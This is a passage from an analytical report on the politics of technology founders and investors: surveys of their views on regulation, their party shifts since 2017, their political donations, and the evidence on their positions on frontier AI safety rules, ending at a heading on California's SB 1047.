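Not all founders share this belief, however. Those who identified as Democrats, about six in ten of the sample, had almost no preference between private and government programmes. They also rated the government's performance slightly higher than ordinary Democrats did, according to Broockman and colleagues' appendix. Founders of both parties tolerate market pricing, but it seems to be mainly founders who are not Democrats who distrust the state's ability to run programmes.

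### What Stanford students believed

If founders' views come from predispositions, people likely to become founders should already hold them. In March 2018 the researchers put the same questions to undergraduates at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. They emailed 325 computer science majors, and 158 replied. The biology department sent the survey to its roughly 150 majors, and 76 replied. The researchers included biology majors to see whether any pattern was specific to computer science or common to Stanford science students.

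| | Founders | Computer science majors | Biology majors | College-educated Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to regulation (0–1) | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Chose "redistribute, do not tightly regulate" | 60% | 57% | 39% | 34% |
| Florists' holiday prices are fair | 96% | 94% | 81% | 48% |
| Do not regulate Uber like taxis | 70% | 61% | 42% | 37% |
| Private-sector unions should have less influence | 76% | 26% | 20% | 39% |

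The computer science majors' views are practically indistinguishable from founders' on pricing and on the choice between combinations of regulation and redistribution. Few of these students can have employed anyone or fought a regulator. Broockman told Gelfand that the patterns appear "before they've founded companies or thought about stock options".

Broockman and colleagues acknowledge that Stanford computer science majors in 2018 may have been anticipating their future interests. They reply that a student who did so consistently would oppose taxes on the wealthy, since many of these students will become wealthy, and would have no reason to side with florists. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a future founder might expect regulation to threaten the company's existence and higher taxes only to reduce a very large fortune.

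The comparison also does not control for gender or family background, which may differ between the two majors. Both groups had chosen their subject before they answered, so the survey cannot separate the effects of studying computer science from the differences that led students to choose it.

On the full regulation scale, the students are much less like founders. Computer science majors oppose regulation more than biology majors by 0.08 points, while founders oppose it more than biology majors by 0.22, so roughly a third of the difference is already present in college. Selection may explain some of the rest, because most computer science majors will never start a company, and those who do may already favor markets the most. People's views may also change after they graduate.

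Attitudes to unions are the best clue that founders acquire some of their political views after university. Only 26% of computer science majors wanted private-sector unions to have less influence, a smaller share than among college-educated Democrats and 50 points below the founders. The researchers expected this, since undergraduates have little direct experience of unions. But the founders' labour views were a large part of what made them look as conservative as Republican donors, and few of the students share those views. Founders seem to develop them either from running a company or from having one to protect.

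### Does running a business change people?

Malhotra, Margalit and Shi (2025), in *The Politics of Small Business Owners*, studied the same problem among small business owners, who lean Republican. There are two broad explanations for this: people who start businesses may already have a Republican temperament (selection), or running a business may make them more conservative (experience). Malhotra, who had also worked on the founder study, expected selection to matter. "I thought that the kinds of people who start small businesses might be different", he told Harrison (2025), in *A Closer Look at Small Business Owners Reveals Their Political Preferences*.

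In early 2024 the researchers surveyed 701 current and former business owners and compared them with 1,586 people who had never owned a business. They found the owners through the public list of applicants to the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic loan scheme. On a party scale running from strong Democrat to strong Republican, owners with employees were 17.7 points closer to the Republican end than non-owners, or 10.2 points after adjusting for age, income, education and similar traits. Owners who worked alone were no more Republican than non-owners.

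That contrast is the most useful result for the experience theory. Both kinds of owner chose to work for themselves, so a taste for independence cannot explain why only those who hire people lean right. Hiring means dealing with payroll, labour law and safety rules. But it also tends to be more common in some industries, such as construction and manufacturing, whose owners may have differed from graphic designers to begin with.

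Personality explained little of owners' politics. Malhotra and colleagues reasoned that a trait could account for those politics only if owners had more of it than other people and it predicted party affiliation. Owners were more willing to take risks and more individualistic, but neither trait predicted whether someone was a Republican. Belief in the moral value of hard work did predict being a Republican, but owners did not hold that belief more strongly than others did.

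Attitudes to regulation met both conditions. Once the researchers adjusted for them, owners with employees were no longer more Republican than non-owners. They take this as a sign that dealing with regulation moves owners to the right. This inference is weak, because Republicans in every occupation tend to dislike regulation, and adjusting for an opinion that correlates with party will shrink almost any partisan gap. The researchers had also planned to measure experience of regulation separately from opinions about it, but they could not distinguish the two and merged them. Owners' own explanations are more persuasive. When Republican respondents explained in their own words why they were Republicans, 31.1% of owners with employees mentioned regulation or the size of government, compared with 11.8% of owners without employees and 12.8% of non-owners.

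Three further comparisons point the same way with varying force:

- **Doctors.** Primary care doctors who practised alone, and so probably owned the practice, were 5.2 points more likely to be registered Republicans than other primary care doctors, or 2.5 points after adjustments. This holds training and profession constant, but doctors still choose whether to open a practice.
- **Inherited firms.** After adjustments, people who had inherited or taken over a business were 10.6 points more Republican than non-owners, and people who had started one only 2.3 points. The researchers argue that selection should produce the reverse, since heirs did less choosing. But a person who inherits the family firm may have inherited the family's politics along with it.
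- **Former owners.** Current owners were 4.9 points more Republican than non-owners after adjustments, and former owners 1.4 points. If experience matters, its effect may fade, but a difference of 3.5 points between the two groups could easily be chance.

Malhotra and colleagues call their work descriptive and say that nobody could plausibly assign people at random to own businesses. Only 0.32% of the people they invited ended up in the sample, compared with the 16% who answered the founder survey. They weighted the results to match the full list of loan recipients, but owners who are unusually interested in politics may still have been more likely to respond.

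Applying this study to technology founders takes some care, because it explains why small business owners are Republicans, and most founders in 2017 were Democrats. After the researchers adjusted for their other views, small business owners did not differ from other people on tax policy. They did differ on regulation, especially the burden of compliance and protections for workers, which is also where founders differ from other Democrats. Malhotra and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance costs rise with the number of employees until a firm has about 500. The typical founder in the 2017 survey had around 100 employees, and so would have had many chances to become frustrated with regulation.

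Opposition that comes from experience does not fit neatly under either conviction or self-interest. An employer who has lost weeks to a badly written labour rule may sincerely conclude that officials do not understand business, and may then apply this conclusion to industries where they have no money at stake. This is compatible with the theory in Broockman and colleagues that work can itself shape predispositions. Together, the two studies suggest that founders have faith in market prices from early on but develop much of their hostility to labour regulation later. Neither study can establish how much of that later hostility is a lesson from experience and how much is a wish for cheaper, more flexible staff.

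### AI as software or as medicine

In 2017, founders thought regulation did more harm than good in technology but helped on balance in pharmaceuticals and finance. Their reaction to safety rules for frontier AI may therefore depend heavily on which of these industries they think AI resembles.

Software companies usually release a product, see what breaks and repair it. A founder who sees AI as another kind of software will probably regard a mandatory safety test as a delay with little benefit. Drug companies must persuade a regulator that a medicine is safe before selling it, because a bad one may do irreversible harm and patients cannot check its safety themselves. A founder who believes a new model could help someone make a biological weapon has similar reasons to want a test before release, and can want one while still favoring markets in general.

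This is an inference from answers about other industries, and it has two weaknesses. First, few of these founders sell drugs, so they could approve of drug regulation with little effect on their own businesses. Second, founders were much less deferential when a medical product came from a technology startup. Most of those polled about 23andMe's genetic tests wanted Congress to overrule the regulator. A founder could accept the comparison with medicine and still think the regulator was too cautious.

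The other reason is that none of the experiments made founders choose between their principles and their money. Questions about florists' prices and public-sector unions are useful tests of conviction because founders have little to lose on them, but for the same reason they can't show whether founders would keep to their principles at a financial loss. Broockman and colleagues leave that conflict to future research. They also note that even people with strong interests can follow their principles at little risk when their own choice is unlikely to affect the outcome. That applies to someone filling in an anonymous survey, but not to a founder or investor whose donation or phone call might decide whether a bill becomes law.

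## How have founders' and investors' party loyalties changed since 2017?

Most of the founders in the 2017 survey had backed Hillary Clinton in 2016, and very few had backed Donald Trump. By 2024 some of the best-known people in technology were campaigning for Trump, and two of them later took jobs in his administration. It is much less clear whether ordinary founders also shifted toward Trump, because nobody seems to have published a comparable survey since.

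### Voice and exit

In 2023 Malhotra borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between two responses to being unhappy with an organisation: staying to argue for change (voice) and leaving (exit). Under Barack Obama, technology leaders used voice, supporting the Democrats on social issues, trade and redistribution while pushing the party to the right on regulation. People also moved back and forth between the administration and the industry.

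Malhotra cited the Congress of Industrial Organizations as an example of voice succeeding. This union federation helped turn a Democratic Party with segregationist leaders into a racially liberal one. He doubted that technology leaders could do the same. The Biden administration had sued Google, and he suspected that many in the industry had also moved right on Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech. If so, they no longer fitted either party and would have to exert influence from outside, which he thought might make their ideology less politically powerful.

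The argument depends heavily on that suspicion. The founders Malhotra surveyed in 2017 were rather like the union federation, in that they agreed with the Democrats on most issues but not on one. The forecast of waning influence also soon proved wrong. Fifteen months later, JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, was vice president, Elon Musk was cutting federal agencies, and the investor David Sacks was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Malhotra had considered that people might leave the Democratic Party, but not how warmly the Republicans would welcome them.

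### The break in July 2024

On 16 July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in a podcast. Andreessen had supported Democratic candidates for years, according to the Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*. On 17 July Sacks posted a list of 17 Trump backers that included Musk and Peter Thiel.

Andreessen and Horowitz gave three main reasons, Fortune (2024) reported. The first, which Andreessen called "the final straw", was a Biden proposal to tax unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold) at 25% a year for people worth more than $100 million. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so Andreessen argued that founders would have to give up part of their company every year to pay the tax in cash. The second was Biden's executive order on AI, which they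 thought would let a few large companies dominate the field. The third was how the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, treated cryptocurrency. Horowitz said the agency had sued more than 30 of their firm's companies, according to Quartz.

Many founders in 2017 wanted to tax millionaires more, but the question they answered was about income. A founder with a modest salary and a fortune in shares could sincerely support a higher income tax and still regard a yearly tax on the shares as ruinous. The complaint about the tax on shares is therefore weak evidence that founders had turned against redistribution, although it does suggest that their support depended on what the government proposed to tax. Few founders would have owed the tax at first, since most are worth far less than $100 million. Andreessen replied that a high valuation in a funding round could push a founder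 over the threshold on paper, and that the threshold would probably fall.

Others who shifted had different reasons. Doug Leone, a former head of the venture firm Sequoia Capital, cited immigration, the deficit and foreign policy. His colleague Shaun Maguire, who had supported Clinton in 2016, gave $300,000 to Trump's campaign but said he disagreed with Republicans most on women's rights (Parvini and O'Brien, 2024, *VCs backing Kamala Harris*). Newcomer's *Crypto, Antitrust and 'American Dynamism' on the Ballot* places Andreessen, Thiel and Maguire in a group that wanted American technology to reshape geopolitics, and describes Sacks as seemingly motivated by contempt for "left-wing wokeism".

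Antitrust enforcement also annoyed many investors, but it does little to explain who left the Democrats, because people in both camps shared much of the irritation with regulators. Lina Khan, Biden's chair of the Federal Trade Commission, sued Amazon, Microsoft and other large companies. Two of her sharpest critics, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Vinod Khosla, backed Kamala Harris, while Vance, Trump's running mate, had praised Khan. Cryptocurrency did not divide people neatly by party either. Chris Larsen, a founder of the payments company Ripple, supported Harris while complaining of the government's "anti-business stand".

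### VCs for Kamala

Leslie Feinzaig, a political independent and former founder who runs a small venture fund, started an open letter called "VCs for Kamala" because she thought a few outspoken people were claiming to speak for the industry. By mid-September 2024, more than 850 investors managing over $300 billion between them had signed it, she wrote in Fortune (2024). Partners at the same firm also disagreed. John O'Farrell, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, backed Harris, and Leone's longtime partner Michael Moritz wrote that Trump's supporters in technology were making a big mistake. In October, Horowitz himself announced that he and his wife would give a "significant" sum to Harris's campaign.

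The group surveyed its own signatories, and Reuters' *Exclusive-Silicon Valley backers want Harris to prioritize abortion rights, pro-tech policies* (2024) first reported the results. Of the about 800 people who had signed by then, 225 replied anonymously. Nearly all thought the Supreme Court was wrong to end the constitutional right to abortion, and 94% wanted more visas for skilled workers. Quartz also reported that 96% felt aligned with Harris on social and economic issues.

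We can learn almost nothing about venture capitalists in general from these figures. Everyone invited to answer had already signed a letter supporting Harris, and only 28% of them responded, presumably the keener ones. The 98% who agreed that a handful of billionaires could not represent the industry's views had joined a group that Feinzaig founded because of that complaint. The claim that 30% of members were Republicans or independents is also too broad, because the organisers never asked about party and the figure covers only respondents who volunteered it.

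The survey is more useful for showing what committed Harris supporters still wanted to change. They asked for a friendlier stance towards startups, and 97% wanted leaders who knew enough about AI and cryptocurrency to regulate them effectively, which could mean more rules or fewer.

They may also have gained from the departure of people like Andreessen. Hirschman thought that people who speak up have more influence when the listener knows they could leave. In her August speech accepting the nomination, Harris promised to help founders get access to capital. Kieran Snyder, who helped lead the group's survey, said that political campaigns rarely mention such things. One of Harris's advisers also told technology officials that she wanted to protect digital assets.

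### What the donations count

No published source appears to track founders, investors and employees separately through the 2020, 2024 and 2026 elections. The available counts cover different people in different years.

The best figures on investors stop just before the July endorsements. Pirate Wires (2024) found that between January and June 2024 the most influential venture capitalists gave $11.9 million to Democrats and $2.8 million to Republicans. Their giving to Republicans had fallen sharply since 2021–2022. Over eleven years, they had given about 20% more to Democrats than to Republicans, a much smaller lead than the industry's reputation suggests. So investors were more evenly divided than the founders in the 2017 survey, even before talk of a shift to the right.

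By that autumn Musk had spent more than $75 million to elect Trump and other Republicans, about six times what all those investors had given Democrats by June. As in 2020, however, employees at his three biggest companies gave overwhelmingly to Democrats, mostly in small amounts, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk’s employees don’t share his politics*. The Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* describes the same pattern at Meta, Alphabet and Apple. Employees had shifted slightly to the right before then. An analysis of the 2022 midterms in The Information's *Follow the Money* found that workers at four big technology companies were giving conservatives a larger share of their donations than in the previous two elections.

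The candidate who receives more money can therefore have fewer backers. In October 2024, Forbes counted 81 billionaires across all industries who backed Harris and about 51 who backed Trump (Berger, 2024, *More billionaires are publicly backing Kamala Harris than Donald Trump*).

Donations grew in the 2026 elections. Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given more than $115 million by May, which made them the largest known donor bloc, ahead of George Soros at $102.9 million and Musk at $85 million, according to Latin Times. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, a tracker of political money from the cryptocurrency and AI industries, had recorded $423 million by August. About 43% went to Trump. Almost half went to two super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates. One promotes cryptocurrency and the other AI, and the tracker lists neither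 under a party. This is close to what Malhotra meant by influence from outside the parties, though he had expected it to be weaker.

The tilt towards Trump extends beyond technology. Of the 20 largest donors across all industries in the 2026 elections, 14 gave only or almost only to Republicans, according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Midterm Megadonors Favor Republicans* (2026). The technology industry's apparent change of sides may partly reflect a wider change in how very rich people give.

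### How many founders changed party?

Voter records are the closest thing to newer data on founders as a group. Kovács and Sels (2025), in *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams*, found that people start companies with others who share their politics more often than would happen by chance. They matched founders on Crunchbase, the database the 2017 survey also used, to voter files from July 2023. Of 2,292 founders, 68% were Democrats and 32% were Republicans.

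This probably isn't a large shift to the right from 2017, when Republicans made up only about a fifth of the founders who identified with either party. At least, the data can't establish such a shift. Kovács and Sels looked only at companies that had started since 2015 and had two or more founders, all of whom had registered as Democrats or Republicans. The 2017 survey drew on a list from 2013 and asked people which party they identified with or leaned towards. The difference in samples or in measures of party loyalty could each move the figure by several points.

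Only 8% of the founders had switched between the two parties since 2015, within the 6–9% range that Kovács and Sels cite for Americans generally. The records do not capture founders who left the Democrats to become independents, which may be the most natural move for someone who fits neither party. The records also end a year before the 2024 endorsements, and a registered Democrat can vote for a Republican.

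Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, voted 68% to 28% for Harris. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reported that the county had swung 8 points towards Trump, but so had California as a whole. The head of the county's Republican Party said that few of its new members came from technology. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of the area in Congress, put Trump's supporters at "a third or less" of the local technology community. Khanna's figure is a partisan guess, and most of the county's voters are not founders, but neither his figure nor the county's vote gives any sign of a mass switch to the Republicans.

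The well-known list that Sacks posted is weak evidence that founders changed sides. Broockman and colleagues had sampled 8,499 founders and chief executives. If 9% of them backed Trump in 2016, as 9% of the survey's respondents did, that is about 750 people, so Sacks could have found 17 Trump supporters even if no founder had changed sides. Some of the 17 had changed sides, and a few were rich enough to have outsized influence. But most were investors by then, and the survey was not designed to represent investors.

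### Courting Democrats again

Some of those who drew close to Trump had not become Republicans. Mark Zuckerberg gave $1 million to the inauguration fund a few months after Trump threatened to imprison him, which looks more like an attempt to protect himself than a sign of loyalty. In 2017, Google's co-founder and its chief executive joined employees in a walkout over Trump's immigration restrictions. But when employees protested in San Jose in April 2025, Riccardi found no technology executives there.

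The alliance came under strain in autumn 2026. In October, technology companies that had spent two years courting Trump began courting Democrats too, as the party was expected to gain in the midterm elections, according to Raw Story's *Panicked phone calls fly from Trump’s corporate allies after ‘cardinal sin’* (2026). Democrats then won races across the country, helped by anger over data centres and fear of AI. Some technology leaders started planning "a dramatic shift in strategy", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026). The industry could not rely on the right either, because prominent conservatives were pressing Trump to break with it, according to Curi's *MAGA figures hope Jensen Huang's spy scandal finally breaks Trump's embrace* (2026). Malhotra's description of an industry that fits neither party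 has held up better than his forecast about its influence.

### Did the founders move, or did the parties?

On one reading, founders' views on regulation stayed the same while the parties changed. American Affairs makes this case, arguing that the technology industry was never fully aligned with the Democrats, even under Obama. Krugman, in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, agrees that the Biden administration turned to regulation, but he thinks the Democrats had good cause because the big platforms had begun to exploit their users. Republicans meanwhile embraced cryptocurrency and promised to limit AI rules, according to a Washington Post analysis quoted by FlowingData (2025). Two of the three reasons given in the Andreessen Horowitz podcast concern regulation, and the wariness behind them is consistent with the 2017 results.

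This reading doesn't explain why founders would accept Trump's positions on trade and immigration, the issues on which they were most liberal in 2017. His party wanted tariffs and fewer visas, so anyone who left the Democrats with their opinions unchanged must have decided that regulation now mattered more than both. That change in priorities could have come from financial pressure as easily as from principle. American venture funds raised $173 billion in 2022, and then fundraising fell by 60% in 2023 as interest rates rose and fewer startups were sold or went public, according to The New York Review of Books. Investors who badly need to sell companies will resent an antitrust regulator more than investors who are raising record sums will.

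The other explanation is that views on social questions and redistribution also changed. Sacks's hostility to "wokeism", Leone's worries about immigration and Malhotra's own suspicion all fit this explanation. But the 2017 survey did not ask about lockdowns, diversity programmes or content moderation. A founder who favoured same-sex marriage and gun control in 2017 may have disliked vaccine mandates from the start, without any change in views. People can also switch parties while changing few of their views. Maguire, for example, switched his support to Trump but still disagreed with Republicans about women's rights.

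The first reading fits the public record better, at least for the investors who explained themselves at length. There is no good evidence that the thousands of founders who never publicly explained their politics changed their party or their opinions. Hoffman and Andreessen objected to the same regulators while backing opposite candidates, so a founder's party is a poor guide to their views on regulation, including AI regulation.

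## What do founders and investors say about AI rules when studied as a group?

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of founders or investors what they think of AI safety rules. The systematic evidence comes mainly from comments that companies and venture firms sent to the White House in 2025, a survey of 56 investors, and an analysis of 14 texts by prominent executives and investors. In their comments, venture firms pressed for lighter regulation than most large technology companies did. The evidence on what founders privately believe is much weaker, especially on catastrophic risk.

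### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump signed an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI, which told officials to write a national AI Action Plan. The White House asked for public comments between 6 February and 15 March, and later published 10,068 of them. For the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of these comments closely, including 16 from large technology companies and four from the venture capital industry. They also used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to label the whole set.

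The model sorted commenters into three groups: 16 named companies ("Big Tech"), other technology companies and venture firms ("Small Tech"), and everyone else ("Civil Society"). It also gave most comments two labels from a list of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" for comments focused on speed and deregulation and "safety advocate" for those focused on long-term and catastrophic risks. The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society.

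These labels are rough. When the researchers compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the two models agreed on a commenter's group about 99% of the time but on the outlook only about 85%. Carvão's later paper with Adler and colleagues, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), warns that the scores commercial language models give policies vary with the prompt and the model.

"Civil Society" is also a misleading name for a group that includes JPMorgan, government bodies and thousands of private individuals. The model had instructions to put every trade association in that group, whatever its industry, so the National Venture Capital Association, which lobbies for investors, counts as civil society. The researchers counted it as venture capital in their close reading, so the close reading is better evidence on investors, even though it covers only four investor submissions.

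### Where venture firms and large companies parted

Industry commenters mostly agreed that the United States should lead in AI and that federal law should override a patchwork of state laws. They disagreed about what the federal government should require. Microsoft and IBM favoured voluntary standards and good documentation, while OpenAI and Meta put more weight on moving fast. Anthropic was the main exception, writing that if there is evidence of critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required to test their systems".

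Carvão and colleagues found that the venture firms were the most deregulatory part of the industry. True Ventures called mandatory assessments of an algorithm's impact a "gut punch to startups" and opposed making developers pay for harm that others do with their models. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI, and objected to rules based on "speculative fear". This objection would rule out most frontier safety regulation, which is meant to prevent a kind of disaster that has not happened yet. General Catalyst's policy institute also wanted to override state laws, but it asked for a national standard in their place, along with public research centres and job training.

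Civil society groups wanted more enforceable rules and generally welcomed state laws. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for legally binding bias audits, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted the public to have a say before government agencies buy AI systems. Another 463 comments, with only one valid label each, were mostly deeply hostile to AI, and many called its use of copyrighted work theft. Much of the disagreement between industry and civil society was therefore about discrimination, surveillance and copyright. A company's position on those subjects is weak evidence of its position on tests for biological weapons.

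Carvão and colleagues conclude that calls for light regulation are "a disguised way to promote no regulation". That may be true of some commenters, but it doesn't fit General Catalyst's request for a national standard very well. The companies also wrote their comments to lobby an administration that had just announced it wanted fewer barriers, so a company that could live with binding rules had little reason to say so. A firm's submission also may not reflect the views of everyone in it.

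Businesses also tend to cite less evidence than others when they comment on AI rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. It found this gap when comparing comments of equal length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least through comments. It also suggests that a business comment is better evidence of what the company wants than of why it wants it.

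Counting how many firms asked for each rule would be more useful for understanding the dispute over AI rules than counting how many held each outlook. The think tank IFP has built a database of the recommendations in the same 10,068 submissions, which could be a starting point. Any such count would still cover only the firms that chose to make a submission.

### Investors who see money in responsible AI

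In *Pioneering VC Survey*, Fehlinger (2026) reported that over 90% of the venture capitalists surveyed saw major investment opportunities in "responsible" AI infrastructure, such as tools for checking AI systems and managing their risks. Seventy-three percent thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially.

Reframe Venture, which promotes responsible investing, ran the survey with Project Liberty Institute and ImpactVC between September 2025 and February 2026. The philanthropic investor Omidyar Network helped host the conference where they released the results. The 56 respondents worked in North America, Europe and elsewhere, so the results would not describe American investors specifically even if the sample were perfect.

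The sample was far from perfect, partly because most of the people invited had already joined a group for investors who care about responsible investment. According to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025), the organisers distributed the survey through Reframe Venture's community, which includes 500 venture capitalists "dedicated to responsible investment", and through ImpactVC's network of more than 700 members. In *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up*, Reframe Venture (2025) told its newsletter readers that 50 investors had replied and that it wanted 100, and asked them to pass the link along. The survey ended with 56 responses. Because anyone could forward the link, nobody can calculate a meaningful response rate.

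The survey's organisers also had a stake in the result. Reframe Venture offers training in responsible AI, and during the survey period it and its partners released a tool to help investors vet AI companies. A finding that investors see an opportunity but lack the skills to pursue it helps promote such a tool. The finding may still be true, but a survey by an organisation with nothing to promote would be more convincing.

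The survey's less flattering answers are more informative. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an article by the survey's research lead, reports that only 14% of respondents, or about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risks as good. UK Private Capital (2026) reported that fewer than half included responsible AI in their checks before investing. These investors were recruited through responsible-investment networks, so typical investors probably do no better.

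ImpactAlpha also reports that 84% of respondents were concerned about AI disempowering its human users. The article describes this as an operational and social problem for businesses that adopt AI, so respondents may have been thinking of an office worker who can no longer overrule the software, rather than a general loss of control over AI.

### Selling safety and requiring it

An investor can sincerely believe that responsible AI is good business and still oppose every frontier safety rule. Suppose a startup sells hospitals a tool that writes up doctors' notes. Hospitals will pay more for a reliable one, so the startup has a good reason to make it reliable even without a law. The investor may even prefer no law, because reliability is a better selling point when competitors don't have to offer it.

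The same hospital has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, because most of the benefit goes to people who never bought the model. Economists call the harm in such cases an externality, and externalities are the standard argument for regulation.

Self-interest can also lead investors to support regulation. A fund that owns a company selling safety audits would gain a great deal from a law requiring them. So the finding that 91% see an opportunity in responsible AI doesn't show whether respondents favour binding rules or, if they do, whether their motive is the public's interest or their own.

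Hemant Taneja, who runs General Catalyst, argued in a 2022 book that companies whose technology "does good" and avoids harmful side effects will win in the market. In 2025 his firm's institute asked the White House to override state AI laws. These positions are consistent if markets reward good behaviour and state laws mainly add costs.

The investor survey's questions about regulation seem to have covered how well investors understood it and what difficulties it caused. ImpactAlpha reported that respondents found uncertainty about the rules more frustrating than the cost of complying with them. Either clear, strict rules or a promise not to regulate would end that uncertainty, so the finding doesn't show whether respondents wanted more regulation or less.

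Other investor surveys have the same limitation. Finextra (2025) reported that the share of venture investors who named regulation as an obstacle to adopting new technology had fallen from 55% to 39%. The finding comes from PitchBook's *H1 2025 VC Tech Survey* (2025), which had 32 respondents, so 39% is about a dozen people. Naming regulation as an obstacle also doesn't mean an investor opposes it, since a person can consider a rule an obstacle to sales and still think it worth having.

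### Fourteen texts by seven leaders

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied the writings of some of the most powerful people in AI. By the "doctrine" he means an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve complicated social problems. It closely resembles the solutionism that Nachtwey and Seidl looked for in 2020, but this study deals specifically with AI.

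He began with 19 people, including the heads of leading AI companies and the managing partners of large venture firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. He looked for essays, opinion pieces and book chapters of at least 750 words published since 2017. He narrowed 32 texts to two by each of the seven people who had written most substantially on the subject: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Taneja. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, are missing because neither had published a suitable text.

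Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences as supporting or contradicting the doctrine. Each label counts for one or two points, and he adjusts the totals for length by expressing them per 1,000 words. A text then gets two scores:

- Adherence = supporting points − contradicting points
- Balance = the smaller of the two totals ÷ their sum

A text with 10 supporting points and 5 contradicting points has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 5/15, or about 0.33. A balance of 0 means the text is completely one-sided, and 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

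The typical text moderately supported the doctrine, but the scores varied widely. Andreessen's two essays supported it in extreme, one-sided terms, while Amodei's 2023 speech on Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly against it. Ten of the 14 texts both promised a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one.

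The variation is good evidence that AI leaders do not all write alike. The evidence for a trend over time is much weaker because it comes from only two texts per person, on different subjects. Pichai's earlier text was an article titled "Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI", and his later one was about a summit promising "a golden age of innovation". The second would probably score higher even if his views had not changed. Altman's texts went from moderate to extreme between July and September 2024, which more likely reflects a different topic and audience than a change in his views.

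The scoring also makes it hard to separate faith in technology from views on regulation. A sentence gets two supporting points if it answers a concern with a technical solution, and two contradicting points if it proposes a non-technical one, such as a law. A founder who fears extinction and wants far more technical safety research could therefore score as a believer in the doctrine. In 13 of the texts, the writer acknowledged risks and then managed or justified them in a way that supported the doctrine, which Pérez-Urbina regards as a persuasive tactic. It may be, but people who write about a problem usually also propose a solution, and engineers often propose technical ones.

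Eighteen of the 19 did not sign a March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, which he also treats as a sign that they disagreed with the safety movement. But people can evidently reject a pause and still say that the danger is real, since two months later Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Pérez-Urbina warns that the scores do not objectively measure anyone's beliefs. To learn whether an author means what he writes, a researcher would need interviews, private records or evidence of what the author did when acting on the belief would have hurt his interests.

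### What nobody has asked founders

The closest poll on a named AI law is appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which polled 113 startups in the European Union and 15 venture capitalists about the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. Half of the startups expected the law to slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. Of the 15 investors, 11 (73%) expected it to make European startups less competitive, though ActuIA noted that even those who already knew the law knew it only superficially.

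In *AI Act Impact Survey*, the organisers Liebl and Klein also took a position, complaining of a "strong imbalance in the regulatory discussions" that they said would make Europe lose its capacity to innovate. The survey's answers are predictions about what the law would do. A founder could expect it to slow innovation and still accept that in exchange for safer products. The survey also appeared less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, before most founders had given much thought to frontier models.

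The questions in larger polls are less specific. The venture firm Atomico's 2025 survey reached more than 2,500 founders, investors and others, according to Sifted's *10 key findings from Atomico's State of European Tech report* (2025). The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reported that 70% of founders in the survey thought Europe was too restrictive for young technology companies, but that question covers much more than AI law. In the United States, guests at a roundtable covered in Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* (2026) warned that conflicting state laws could kill small companies. Neither these guests nor the people who signed letters about bills such as SB 1047 are a representative sample of founders and investors.

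By contrast, pollsters have put the basic question to the American public. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. No published poll of founders or investors seems to ask this, or to ask how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. That leaves several specific gaps:

- **Risk:** how likely founders and investors think a catastrophe is, and whether they have in mind 50 deaths or human extinction.
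- **Rules:** whether they would accept disclosure, testing, liability or licensing for frontier models, and which companies they think each rule should cover.
- **Groups:** whether founders of frontier AI companies, founders who merely buy AI from them, and venture capitalists give different answers.
- **Causes:** whether the people who are wariest of regulation in general are also the ones who oppose frontier safety rules, once differences in how dangerous they think AI is are taken into account.

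The last gap matters most for explaining founders' positions, and a researcher can fill it only by asking the same people both sets of questions. The researcher could reuse most of the design of Broockman and colleagues' 2017 survey, drawing a random sample of founders, repeating the old questions about regulation, and adding new ones about catastrophic risk and specific AI rules. If founders who dislike regulation but fear catastrophe mostly support mandatory tests, then their beliefs about the danger matter more than their general politics. If they mostly oppose the tests, their dislike of regulation probably explains much of their position.

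## How did founders and investors divide over California's SB 1047?

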